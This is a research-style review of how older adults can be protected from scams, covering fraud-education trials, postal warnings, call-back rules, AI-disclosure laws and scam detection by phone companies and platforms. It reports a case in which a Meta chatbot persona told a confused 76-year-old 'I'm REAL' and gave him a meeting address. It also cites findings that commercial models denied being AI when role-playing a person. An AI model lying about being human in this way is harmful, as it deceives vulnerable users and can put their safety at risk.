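Fear of scams can cut older people off from honest callers. In *Engaging Community-Dwelling Older Adults in Research*, older participants and a community coordinator said this fear made people wary of genuine calls from researchers. The researchers left voicemails explaining who they were and told people when to expect the next call, but this helped only somewhat.

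### Learning to spot a scam

Scam education teaches people to examine the offer or request instead of the voice, so it can also protect them from human criminals. One of the most careful trials is Burke, Kieffer and colleagues' *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (2021), which had funding from the educational foundation of FINRA, a regulator of American brokerage firms. The 1,976 American adults who took part in May 2019 had an average age of 54. Some watched a three-minute video about tricks fraudsters use, such as promising enormous returns or saying an offer is about to end. Others read the same information, and a control group got no training.

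Everyone then rated how likely they would be to invest in two offers based on real frauds and one honest offer, on a scale from 1 to 10. After three months, half of the trained participants got a reminder, which was the video if they had read the text and the text if they had seen the video. Six months after the training, participants rated the same offers and some new ones:

| Training | Fraudulent offers, straight away | Honest offer, straight away | Fraudulent offers, six months later |
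|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Text | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Video | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Either one, plus a reminder | | | 5.2 |

Training immediately reduced interest in the fraudulent offers by about 40% and in the honest one by roughly 10%. Six months later, a single lesson no longer had a measurable effect. With a reminder, about a quarter of the original effect remained, and trained people were no more wary of honest offers than untrained people. At six months, every group still found the fraudulent offers more attractive than the honest ones.

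The reminder helped people in the top two-thirds of cognitive test scores but made no detectable difference to the bottom third. Reading the text once may even have harmed the bottom third. Six months later, low scorers who had read it once put the chance of losing money on the fraudulent offers about six percentage points lower than untrained people with similar scores did. Burke and colleagues compared people by cognitive ability and financial knowledge, not by age, but the result is discouraging for older adults whose judgement is beginning to decline, since they need the most protection. Participants also judged imaginary investments, with no salesman on the phone.

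Practising spotting scams may work better than reading advice about them. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes* describes an experiment by Clifford Robb and Stephen Wendel with more than 1,000 people. One group spent less than five minutes sorting genuine emails from fraudulent ones, and learned the right answer after each. Days later, they were better at recognising scams. Groups that had only read advice, including the Social Security Administration's warnings, did not improve. The center's *Yes, You Can be Trained to Detect Imposter Scams* reports that the ability to recognise these scams peaked at about age 49, so retirees had more room to improve than people in middle age.

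Hanoch and colleagues report that the benefit of similar interactive training lasted two to three weeks in another trial, and that participants did not become more suspicious of genuine messages. In a Kenyan trial, people who got tips about fraudulent texts flagged more scams but also more genuine texts. A trial that tests people only on scams would not detect this increase in false alarms.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, designed their training for older people. They split 144 older adults in China into four groups. One group chatted with GPT-4o playing a scammer, another tried to talk a GPT-4o "victim" out of falling for a scam, and a third read chat logs of scams. The control group only read educational material. Everyone then read new scam stories and picked out the tricks in them. People who had talked with the scammer or the victim did better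 than the control group, and those who had advised the victim scored highest.

Part of the helpers' advantage may have come from longer conversations. Many people who faced the scammer sensibly stopped talking, so that group saw all three tricks in only 35% of conversations, compared with 90% for the helpers. Suspicion hindered some helpers, who insisted that the "victim" must be a scammer too.

About a month later, 84 people returned, and their scores did not differ significantly between groups. The training had not clearly worn off, because the trained groups scored about as well as before and the control group had improved slightly. Only 19 members of the control group came back, so the follow-up could easily have missed a real difference. Deng and colleagues used no honest messages in the test, so the trial can't show whether the training made people too suspicious.

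### Warnings by phone and post

Some trials have measured how people behave when they don't know they are being tested. The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* describes one with people who had already fallen for telemarketing scams. Older volunteers phoned to warn them about a scam. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant called with a fake offer to help them apply for a federal grant, for a $279 fee.

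People who had received a warning were less likely than the control group to accept the offer outright. A warning about the same scam had this effect after two weeks but not after four, while a warning about a different scam still had it after four. It isn't clear why, and the difference could be due to chance. The warning about a different scam also led more people to accept while expressing doubts, but those doubts might not protect them from a persistent criminal.

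The best evidence of a change in real behaviour comes from a trial of warnings sent by post. *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which was run with the US Postal Inspection Service and involved 2,253 people who had fallen for mail fraud. Over four months, the share who were defrauded again was five percentage points lower among those who got warnings than among those who got nothing (p = 0.029).

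*A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail about what appears to be the same trial, and describes the participants as older victims. Inspectors intercepted replies to scams and matched the return addresses to people in the trial. A single letter reduced the rate of repeat victimisation by 8.6%. A letter followed by five more mailings reduced it by 22.4%, which still left more than three-quarters of it. Tracking replies by return address couldn't detect losses to phone or online scams.

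General warnings may be less effective. Hanoch and colleagues describe a Danish trial in which a fraud warning to 11,447 bank customers aged 40 and over had no effect on how many later became victims. *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), by the FTC's Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group, describes a small study in which a leaflet about technical support scams no longer helped after two weeks.

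Even a well-timed warning can fail if the scammer has prepared the victim for it. The review describes people who saw warning signs in shops while buying gift cards for scammers, but the scammers had told them to ignore the signs. It also cites research suggesting that strong emotion makes earlier warnings harder to remember.

### Checking through another channel

Under a call-back rule, people hang up and ring a number they already have before they pay anyone or share account details. *BVI* (2026), a proposal for verifying identity claims, explains that the original call is poor evidence of who is calling because the recipient can judge only how the caller sounds and how well she knows the script, and criminals can now fake both cheaply.

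Calling back works equally well against a crude recording, a perfect voice clone or a human impostor, so the rule won't go out of date when voice generators improve. If the woman rings her grandson's usual number, he can tell her that he is at work and hasn't crashed a car. Calling back also does little harm to honest callers. If her pharmacy's AI assistant asks for payment, she can ring the pharmacy and pay a few minutes later.

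The rule also largely avoids the base-rate problem, because she acts on what callers ask for, not how they sound. If 30 of her 1,000 callers ask for money or account details, she has 30 calls to check, however many of the others sound artificial. Checking an honest request takes a short phone call, but she could miss a medical appointment if she hangs up on an honest caller.

She still has to remember the rule, and she must not use a number that the caller gives her. Criminals also try to prevent checking. Hanoch and colleagues retell the case of Charlotte Cowles, an American journalist who handed over $50,000 after callers posing as officials told her to speak to no one. The rule offers little protection against romance scams, because "Anna" has no independent number to ring. It would suit a case like the Missouri house purchase, where the buyer could have rung the title company on a number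 from earlier paperwork.

The closest evidence for a call-back rule is a field test by Kieffer and Mottola, as the FTC's Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group describes it. People who had learned about scammers' tactics and the value of delaying and checking were much less likely to respond to a later fraudulent offer. Because they learned both, the advice to delay may not have been what helped. In an older experiment, people who planned for themselves how to end a telemarketing call were less responsive to a later test call. Rehearsing the exact steps might therefore help more than hearing the rule.

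A family code word is a secret word that relatives agree to ask for in an emergency. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study with blind and low-vision people, describes a participant whose family adopted code words after fake emergency calls with AI-generated voices targeted older people she knew. Her case shows that the idea appeals to some families, but no published trial appears to have tested whether code words prevent fraud.

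The reasoning behind the code word is sound, because a scammer who can copy a voice still doesn't know the secret word. But an 80-year-old might forget to ask for it while her grandson seems to be crying, or the caller might talk her into saying it first. Her real grandson might also forget it after an accident. Researchers could test this by having families choose a word and agree to receive a fake emergency call within the next year. Until someone does, it makes more sense to call the grandson first and use the code word as an extra check if he doesn't answer.

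### The case for education

Education leaves decisions with the older person. Someone who has learned how investment scams work can still invest as she likes, whereas a bank that blocks her payment may be wrong about what she wants. Education is also cheap, since showing a video to a million people costs little more than showing it to a thousand. And a lesson about false urgency can apply to scammers posing as a grandson, a tax official or an investment adviser.

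Community programmes already give such lessons, including Seniors Against Scams, which the National Council on Aging runs in American senior centres, and Money Smart for Older Adults, a classroom course from two federal agencies. Deng and colleagues criticise these programmes for mostly presenting information without letting people practise. The trials of email training support that criticism, and the trials of reminders and repeated letters suggest that a single session won't be enough.

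Some newer programmes also prepare people to get help. Hanoch and colleagues describe a three-session pilot in which participants chose a trusted advocate and listed their finances. Risk factors for fraud fell among the first 50 participants, which is weaker evidence than a fall in losses. The review also cites a survey in which more than a quarter of older adults could not recall getting any fraud advice in the previous six months. They preferred to hear it from friends and family, so relatives may be better placed than agencies to give reminders.

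### Blame makes victims less likely to report

Critics can object that this approach blames victims for failing an almost impossible test. If a leaflet tells people they can recognise a voice clone by listening carefully, anyone who is fooled looks careless. Yet even the young adults in Ivory and colleagues' experiment did little better than guessing. The objection is weaker against a call-back rule, which most people can follow, but a frightened person may still forget the rule and blame herself afterwards.

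Blame can also weaken education. The FTC's advisory group cites a survey of 2,000 adults in which 83% said other people were more likely than they were to be scammed. Respondents described likely victims as elderly, uneducated and gullible. Older people who don't see themselves that way may ignore a warning because they think it is meant for someone else. The group therefore advises against words and pictures that reinforce the stereotype.

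Many victims blame themselves too. Hanoch and colleagues cite a survey of 600 fraud victims in which 47% did so, and data suggesting that close to 90% of victims don't report the crime to anyone. Embarrassment is one reason, but victims may also not know whom to tell, or may not trust the police to help. In interviews, victims of cryptocurrency romance scams said shame had discouraged them from reporting, and some who did report were told the police could do little. We can't tell from these figures how many more people would report if nobody blamed them.

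Victims who tell no one about a fraud can lose more money. A bank has a chance of freezing a transfer only if someone reports it before the money moves on. Relatives can't help stop a second payment if they don't know about the first. The postal warnings that reduced repeat fraud also depended on inspectors knowing who the victims were. Fraud lessons could therefore teach people whom to ring after a payment and explain that skilled criminals fool careful people too.

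## Does telling people they are talking to an AI protect them?

On 25 March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, 76, left his home in Piscataway, New Jersey, for New York City to visit "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character he took for a young woman. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, had created the character. A stroke in 2017 had ended Wongbandue's career as a chef, he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and his wife had booked him a dementia screening. He fell on the way to the station and died three days later.

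Horwitz (2025) reported the story for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the family's account and the chat transcript of about a thousand words. Meta disclosed that Billie was an AI in a line at the top of the chat, which stated that AI generated the messages, and with the letters "AI" in small type under her name. But the first few messages pushed the line off the screen, and her picture had a blue tick next to it, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic.

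Wongbandue told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused. When it suggested meeting, he asked repeatedly whether it was real. It answered "I'm REAL" and later gave him an address and a door code. His daughter thinks he would probably have stopped believing in the woman if the chatbot hadn't lied, though nobody can know that. His family tried to keep him at home, and his wife even hid his phone, but they couldn't correct the lie because they found the messages only after his fall.

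Meta declined to comment on the death. Its internal rules for chatbots, more than 200 pages long, did not stop the chatbots from telling users they were real or proposing to meet. After Reuters asked about the rules, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic role play with children but kept those that allowed it with adults. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Billie was still suggesting dates and invited a Reuters reporter to a rooftop bar. Billie's Instagram account later went offline, according to The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*.

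Federal lawmakers have focused on children. The GUARD Act, which a Senate committee approved unanimously in April 2026, would ban AI companions for minors. It would also require chatbots to disclose that they are not human (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Roll Call reports that an amendment kept the disclosure at the start of each conversation but dropped a plan to repeat it every 30 minutes. In May 2026 the bill was awaiting a full Senate vote.

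### Where a disclosure can fail

A disclosure is a statement, label or signal that tells people they are dealing with an AI. It protects them only if they notice it, understand it, remember it when it matters and act on it. If 80% of the people who reach each step succeed at it, about 41% complete all four.

Wongbandue may not have seen, understood or remembered the notice that he was talking to an AI. His first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typo, so he may never have looked at the top of the screen, where the notice was. He may also not have known what "AI" meant. When his daughter saw the messages and said, "Mom, it's an AI," his wife, a retired hospital worker, replied, "It's a what?" Even if he read and understood the notice, he could have forgotten it by the time the chatbot invited him to visit.

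People with other impairments would have trouble at different points. A blind person can't see a label, and someone with hearing loss can miss a sentence at the start of a call while adjusting the volume. Someone with memory loss may understand a notice but forget it ten minutes later. The disclosure experiments below did not test these groups separately, so the comparisons for them rest mostly on reasoning.

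### Labels and reminders

A written label is easy to add and, if it stays on the screen, people can check it again. But believing a label does not always change how people respond. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds, regardless of age.

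Despite that result, a label might still have helped Wongbandue. The participants had little reason to react to the label, because an argument about college sports can be equally good whoever wrote it. Wongbandue was planning to visit a woman, and if he had taken in the label, he would have learned that she did not exist.

Repeated reminders could help people who forget or never saw the first notice. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, argues in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that even people who know they are talking to an AI start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts their growing emotional attachment. But people learn to ignore a notice that keeps reappearing, a habit known as banner blindness.

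*How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues, 2005) tested what younger and older adults remembered after being told that certain consumer claims were false. Repeating the warning helped older adults in the short term, but three days later it had made them more likely to remember the claims as true, perhaps because the claims had become familiar and they had forgotten the warning. Later research has mostly failed to reproduce this reversal, so the study is not a good reason to avoid reminders. It does suggest stating what the chatbot is ("Billie is a computer program") instead of only saying that Billie is not a person, because someone who forgets the "not" will remember Billie as a person.

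The timing of reminders probably matters more than their number. A notice every three hours would not help during a 20-minute chat in which a chatbot gives out an address. A notice that appears when the conversation turns to meeting, money or whether the chatbot is real would reach the person just before a decision and rely less on their memory. However, the software would have to recognise those moments reliably.

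### Spoken notices

The clearest evidence that disclosure can change behaviour comes from sales calls. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied more than 6,200 customers who got a call from either a chatbot or a human salesperson. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient salespeople. When the chatbot disclosed before the conversation that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who knew were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent.

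A notice that people hear first can therefore have a large effect. But these callers were selling a legitimate product, and customers turned it down more because a machine was calling than because of the offer itself. If the woman of 75 reacted the same way to her pharmacy's AI assistant, she could miss a warning about her medicines. The experiment also took place years before most people talked to AI regularly, so the effect may be smaller now. The result also shows why companies might want to make a disclosure as easy to miss as possible, since an honest one can lose them most of their sales.

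A spoken notice lasts only a few seconds, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) recommend repeating it in longer calls, especially after an interruption. They also recommend combining speech, text and symbols where possible, so that a person who misses one can notice another. A tone may help people with poor sight, but the guidelines don't accept a tone alone, presumably because callers would first have to learn what it means.

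### An artificial voice

If AI voices always sounded robotic, listeners who missed or forgot a disclosure at the start of a call could still tell that the caller was an AI. *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2025) proposes passing AI speech through a ring modulator, an old audio effect that makes a voice sound metallic and buzzing. The effect is simple and cheap, and people already know it from robots in films.

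The effect would have to be strong. Older listeners were worse at picking out WaveNet voices, so a faint buzz could mainly help the people who need it least. But a strong buzz might make the words harder to follow for people with hearing loss, who could then mishear a dose or an appointment time. Researchers could settle this by playing the same messages with different amounts of distortion to people over 70, including hearing-aid users, and measuring how many recognise the machine and how many understand the message.

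Companies also have a reason to avoid metallic voices, since people in Cohn and colleagues' survey thought answers were more accurate when a natural-sounding voice was added. A metallic voice might remove some of that added trust, which would be useful if the trust was undeserved but a drawback if the answers were right.

### An honest answer

Wongbandue asked the chatbot outright whether it was real. A truthful answer would have reached him when he had doubts, without requiring him to read small type or remember anything. It also wouldn't have burdened users who didn't ask.

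A rule that AIs must answer honestly when asked if they are AI doesn't help people who never become suspicious enough to ask. Asking also helps only if the answer is true, and Gressel and colleagues found that commercial models denied being AI when told to play a person. A false answer may be worse than none, because it can remove a doubt that would otherwise have grown.

An opening notice therefore helps people who would never think to ask whether they are talking to an AI, and an honest answer helps those who missed or forgot the notice. Even both might not be enough for someone as confused as Wongbandue, who went even though his wife and daughter begged him not to.

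### Many people already know

Disclosure can correct the mistaken belief that a chatbot is a person, but people can respond socially to a machine even when they know what it is. In *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot*, Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) asked 98 people to chat online with a partner. They told some that the partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person, though a person wrote all the replies. Talking about feelings helped people as much, and made them feel as close to their partner, whether they believed it was a chatbot or a person. The sample was small and the study did not focus on older adults, but it suggests that telling people they are talking to a machine doesn't necessarily stop them from bonding with it.

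One expert quoted in Stanford Law School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* doubts that disclosure makes companions much safer, because most users probably don't think their companion is human and keep using it because it meets a need. The expert also objects that disclosure shifts responsibility onto users, since a company can point to the label when something goes wrong. Meta, for example, could have pointed to the "AI" label under Billie's name.

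The objection is strong for someone like Jan Worrell, the ElliQ owner, who always knew her robot was a machine. A daily notice would tell her nothing new, and she might find it patronising. The objection is much weaker for the minority who are confused. A label that 95 users in 100 ignore could still be worthwhile if it stops one of the other five from getting on a train to meet a chatbot, because it barely inconveniences the 95. But a label can't replace a rule against chatbots inviting users to a fictional address.

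### What the law requires in late 2026

The rules differ in who must disclose, when, and whether they make any allowance for old age or impairment:

| Rule | In force since | Who has the duty | When | Do old age or impairment count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2026 | Companies that provide AI systems that interact with people | By the first interaction | Yes |
| California's bot law | July 2019 | People using bots online to deceive others about a sale or a vote | No set time | No |
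| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots, if a reasonable person would be misled | No set time for adults, every three hours for known minors | No |
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | At the start, then every three hours | No, the same notice for everyone |
| FCC ruling on AI voices | February 2024 | People making robocalls | Consent before the call | No |

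The European rule, Article 50 of the AI Act, goes furthest. It has applied since 2 August 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that a recent package delaying other parts of the Act did not change that date. The rule covers chatbots, voice assistants, AI companions and AI agents that make calls or send messages for someone. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

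Companies don't have to disclose an AI that would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant person. The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly. A company must consider an average member of the system's likely audience, and expect less of that person if the audience is likely to include older or disabled people. It can't assume that people recognise chatbots just because they have heard of them. Even a lifelike robotic pet needs a disclosure. *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, advice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists a robotic voice as something that can make an AI obvious, but also includes older people in the audience of any system open to the public. A company that relies on a robotic voice alone is therefore taking a risk.

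The guidelines also address most of what went wrong in Wongbandue's case. They treat one prominent notice as enough in most situations, but call for reminders when a system talks to older people, gives health or financial advice, or could create an emotional attachment. A company must also make sure its system says it is an AI when someone asks what it is or seems confused about it. Under this reading, saying "I'm REAL" would break the rule no matter how large the label was. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

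California's older law covers much less. According to the California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), it bans using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. It doesn't cover a companion bot that does neither. Another bill, AB 410, would have required bots to identify themselves at first contact and answer truthfully when asked, but the California Legislature records that a committee held it back in August 2025.

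California's newer law, SB 243, requires a clear notice on companion chatbots if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test. A company could argue that a reasonable person would have noticed the letters "AI", and the law gives no special weight to a user who has had a stroke. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Chatbots used only for customer service are exempt, so the pharmacy's assistant probably would be too.

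New York's law requires a spoken or written notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then every three hours if the interaction continues (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025). It has no reasonable-person test, and adults of any age get the same notice. The notice must be "clear and conspicuous", but a separate New York State Senate bill would have set the wording and required bold capitals of at least 16 points, which would have suited people with poor eyesight. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users can't sue under the law themselves, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Both states passed further AI laws in October 2026, which Mills (2026) describes as child-safety legislation in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits*.

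Phone calls come under a different American rule. In February 2024, shortly after the fake Biden call, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls. Callers therefore generally need a person's consent before using one. The message must begin by stating who is responsible for the call, but it does not have to mention AI. The FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose the use of AI in August 2024. The February ruling now carries less weight, because the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law.

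### Criminals won't label their machines

These disclosure laws offer little direct protection against the scams that cost older people most, because a criminal who uses a synthetic copy of a grandson's voice to steal $4,000 from his grandmother won't disclose that it is synthetic. The laws also don't cover scam workers who paste ChatGPT's sentences into a chat. The European Commission does not require disclosure for AI text that a human has properly reviewed and sent as the main person in the conversation.

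But a large, lawful company made Billie, and a law could have changed what the chatbot told Wongbandue before he died. Older people may use AI companions, health assistants and customer service lines every day, and regulators can identify and fine the companies that make them.

Supporters of disclosure can also argue that once honest companies label their machines, an unlabelled one will look suspicious. How much this helps depends on how well people can recognise an unlabelled machine. Suppose a woman gets 1,000 calls, of which 920 are from people, 60 from honest companies' AI systems and 20 from criminals'. As in the earlier example, she recognises 80% of AI voices and wrongly suspects 20% of human ones.

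| | No AI caller discloses | Honest AI callers disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Calls she suspects are undisclosed AI | 248 | 200 |
| Of these, calls from criminals' AI | 16 | 16 |
| Share of her suspicions that point to a criminal's AI | 6% | 8% |

Disclosure barely improves the judgement of an older listener who struggles to tell AI voices from human ones, because most of the callers she suspects are people with slightly odd voices. If she recognised every AI voice and never suspected a person, the share of her suspicions that were correct would rise from 25% to 100%. Disclosure therefore works well for someone who can always tell the difference, or for software that detects synthetic speech.

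Criminals could also exploit the labels. A scam caller that introduces itself as "your bank's AI assistant" may seem more trustworthy because people have learned to expect honest companies to disclose their use of AI. The Commission wants AI agents to disclose whom they are acting for as well as that they are AI, and suggests digital credentials that could prove it. Until phones can check such credentials, the person answering has only the caller's word for whom it represents.

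### The unlabelled caller

Labels may also change what people assume about unlabeled calls. In the same example, AI systems make up 8% of all callers but only about 2% of those who don't say they are AI. The woman would be right to think that a caller who says nothing about AI is very probably a person, but that belief would make the 20 unlabeled AI calls more dangerous.

An experiment on news headlines suggests that people do draw this kind of conclusion. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested more than 6,000 people and showed some of them warnings on some of the false headlines. This group gave the unmarked false headlines higher accuracy ratings than the group that saw no warnings did, seemingly because they assumed someone had checked the unmarked headlines. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, because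 a missing mark then meant only that nobody had checked the headline.

The experiment tested whether people believed headlines, not whether they recognized an AI. Reading a headline is also very different from hearing what sounds like a grandson crying on the phone, so the size of any such effect on phone calls is unknown. It could be larger for older adults if they are slower to suspect an AI. Laws that require notices only in some cases would make it easier to mistake an AI without a notice for a person. Someone in New York who sees a notice every day on her companion app could reasonably expect one from any AI that contacts her, but the state's companion law does not cover a criminal's phone call or a text from "Anna".

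The headline experiment also suggests giving honest callers a mark that criminals can't easily copy. A public campaign could teach people that a caller without a label could be a human or an AI, but that is one more thing to remember during a frightening call.

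## Can phones, platforms and AI companies do the detecting instead?

A scam passes through several companies' systems before it reaches an older person. If a criminal calls a 75-year-old woman using a clone of her grandson's voice, an AI company's software may have generated the voice, phone companies carry the call, and her phone plays it. If he reaches her through an advertisement or a fake profile, a social media platform shows it to her. Each of these companies could block the contact or warn her. These safeguards can work even if she believes the scammer, although some, such as warnings, still require her to act.

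Companies can check whether a voice is artificial, whether the number or sender is genuine, and whether the conversation resembles a scam. The table shows which callers would set off an alert if each check worked perfectly:

| Caller | Artificial voice? | False number? | Resembles a scam? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster's voice clone, showing a false number | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| A human fraudster, calling from his own number | No alert | No alert | Alert |
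| Her pharmacy's AI assistant, about a prescription | Alert | No alert | No alert |
| A friend who has lost his voice and speaks through a computer | Alert | No alert | No alert |
| Her real grandson, asking for money after an accident | No alert | No alert | Alert |

Software that detects cloned voices can't catch a human fraudster who uses his own voice. Analyzing the conversation can help catch both kinds of scam, because both depend on persuading the victim to pay quickly and tell no one. But an honest request for money can sound similar, so this check may also warn a grandmother about her real grandson.

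### AI companies can refuse, ban or ask for consent

AI companies can act before a scammer calls anyone. A chatbot can refuse to write a scam script, but a single request often looks innocent. "Grandma, I've crashed the car" could be a line from a radio play, and a scam worker's request to translate or polish a message can look just as harmless.

An AI company can ban an account based on a pattern across many requests instead of a single request. For example, it might notice that a customer is writing affectionate messages to 40 widowers, with the same life story in each. Such a ban could also stop a human fraudster who uses AI only to improve his English. But the company has to examine its customers' conversations to see the pattern, and some of the widowers may have paid by then.

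Voice-cloning services can also check whether the owner of a voice has agreed to the copy. Some ask the speaker to read out a new sentence and compare the reading with the uploaded recording, while others only ask the customer to tick a box. Someone losing his voice to illness could still pass the reading test and keep a copy of his voice, as long as he can still speak.

These checks affect only people who use a company's service. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on voices from 13 generators. Nine of the generators could clone a particular person's voice, and seven of those were open source, so people can run them without an account that a company could close. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many scams the AI companies' checks prevent.

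### Phone companies can check the number

The caller's side fills in the number that appears on a phone's display, so the number can be false. STIR/SHAKEN is a caller authentication system meant to expose false numbers. American regulators have required large phone companies to use it on the internet-based parts of their networks since 2021.

The phone company where a call starts attaches a digital signature with one of three grades. The top grade means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. The middle grade means it knows the customer but not whether the customer may use the number. The lowest grade means it knows only where the call entered its network. The phone company at the other end checks the signature and can then mark the call as verified or treat it with suspicion.

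A valid signature helps verify the caller's number, but not the voice or the request. It could help against criminals who make a government agency's number appear on the screen, but not against fraudsters who call from their own number. A missing signature doesn't prove fraud, because older equipment can't pass signatures on. Someone with a traditional landline may never see the result of the check.

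Phone companies can also block a call before it rings. They choose which calls to block using complaints, lists of numbers that should never make outgoing calls, and suspicious patterns such as thousands of very short calls in an hour. Blocking requires nothing from the older person and can work on a landline. It is better suited to mass robocalls than to a single call carefully planned for one person.

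Phone companies may block a clinic's calls because sending hundreds of reminders in a morning can look like robocalling, and the patient may never learn that a call was blocked. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) describes the harm missed calls can do, drawing on focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94. Younger relatives had advised many of them to avoid unknown callers, and those who ignored such calls completely had missed urgent medical notifications.

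Some phones offer a compromise called call screening, in which an automated voice asks unknown callers for their name and reason for calling before the phone rings. This gives the owner time to think before deciding whether to pick up, but they still have to judge whether the caller is telling the truth.

### Platforms can remove profiles and advertisements

Many of older people's scam losses begin on social media. Removing a fake profile or advertisement protects everyone who would otherwise have seen it, including people who would have believed it.

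Platforms can check profile pictures, among other things. Kim and colleagues gave 19 AI models the same kind of portrait test that people had taken. Two models released in July 2026 had higher sensitivity (d′) than people in their twenties, who scored 2.3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 3.4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.1.

Claude Fable 5 caught every AI portrait, but it also called 22.7% of real photographs AI. GPT-5.6 Sol missed about 13% of the AI portraits and wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the real ones. If a platform checked 1,000 profile pictures and 50 were AI-generated, Claude Fable 5 would catch all 50 but also flag about 216 real people. GPT-5.6 Sol would catch about 44 and flag about 14 real people. Claude Fable 5 is better at telling the two apart, but it would be the worse choice for removing profiles automatically unless the platform could correct its bias toward calling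 photographs AI.

Across the 19 models, about one picture in four also got a different answer at least once when the researchers repeated the test with different example pictures. And an AI-generated portrait doesn't prove fraud, since honest people use such portraits too.

Checking the voices in online clips is less promising. *Audio Deepfake Detectors vs. Real Fraud* (Gajewska, Martinek and Bartuzi-Trokielewicz, 2026) found that leading detectors performed poorly on verified deepfake audio collected from recent fraud, such as scam advertisements. *Reality Check* (Schäfer and Steinebach, 2026) tested detectors on social media clips, with the cut-offs for flagging fakes chosen in advance, as a platform would have to do. The detectors' F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 51%.

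A platform has other evidence that its users can't see. It can check an advertiser's identity documents, or notice that a new account has sent the same greeting to 200 retired men. These checks work whether the pictures and voices are real or artificial. However, a platform earns money from an advertisement for as long as it runs, so the platform has a financial reason to demand strong proof of fraud before removing it.

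### Voice detectors have trouble with unfamiliar voices

A voice detector is a program trained on labelled recordings to tell human speech from synthetic speech. It scores each new recording and flags any that score above a cut-off. In Müller and Choong's 2026 game, a detector classified 94.5% of recordings correctly, more than 20 percentage points better than the players.

Detectors can do much worse on voices unlike those they were trained on. Researchers often measure detectors by their equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to get the same percentage of real and fake recordings wrong. Guessing gives 50%. Mao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race*, tested eight freely available detectors trained on a 2019 collection of recordings. The best had an error rate below 1% on a standard test from 2021,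 but on several newer kinds of synthetic speech, even the best detector for each kind had a rate of about 24% to 26%.

García Martínez-Echevarría, Palacios and colleagues (2026) also trained four detectors on the 2019 collection, and all four were close to guessing on modern voices. Their paper, *The Generalization Gap*, concludes that such detectors offer "at most, a partial security layer" against phone scams. These results don't rule out that detectors trained on newer data would do better. The 2019 collection predates ElevenLabs and other modern voice-cloning systems, according to Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*.

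The best detectors in a 2026 contest were much more accurate on recent voices. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on more than 100,000 recordings in English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese, with synthetic speech from ten generators. The researchers added compression, echoes, background music and other distortions. The winning entry had an equal error rate of 5.1%, compared with 42.6% for a freely available detector trained on the 2019 collection.

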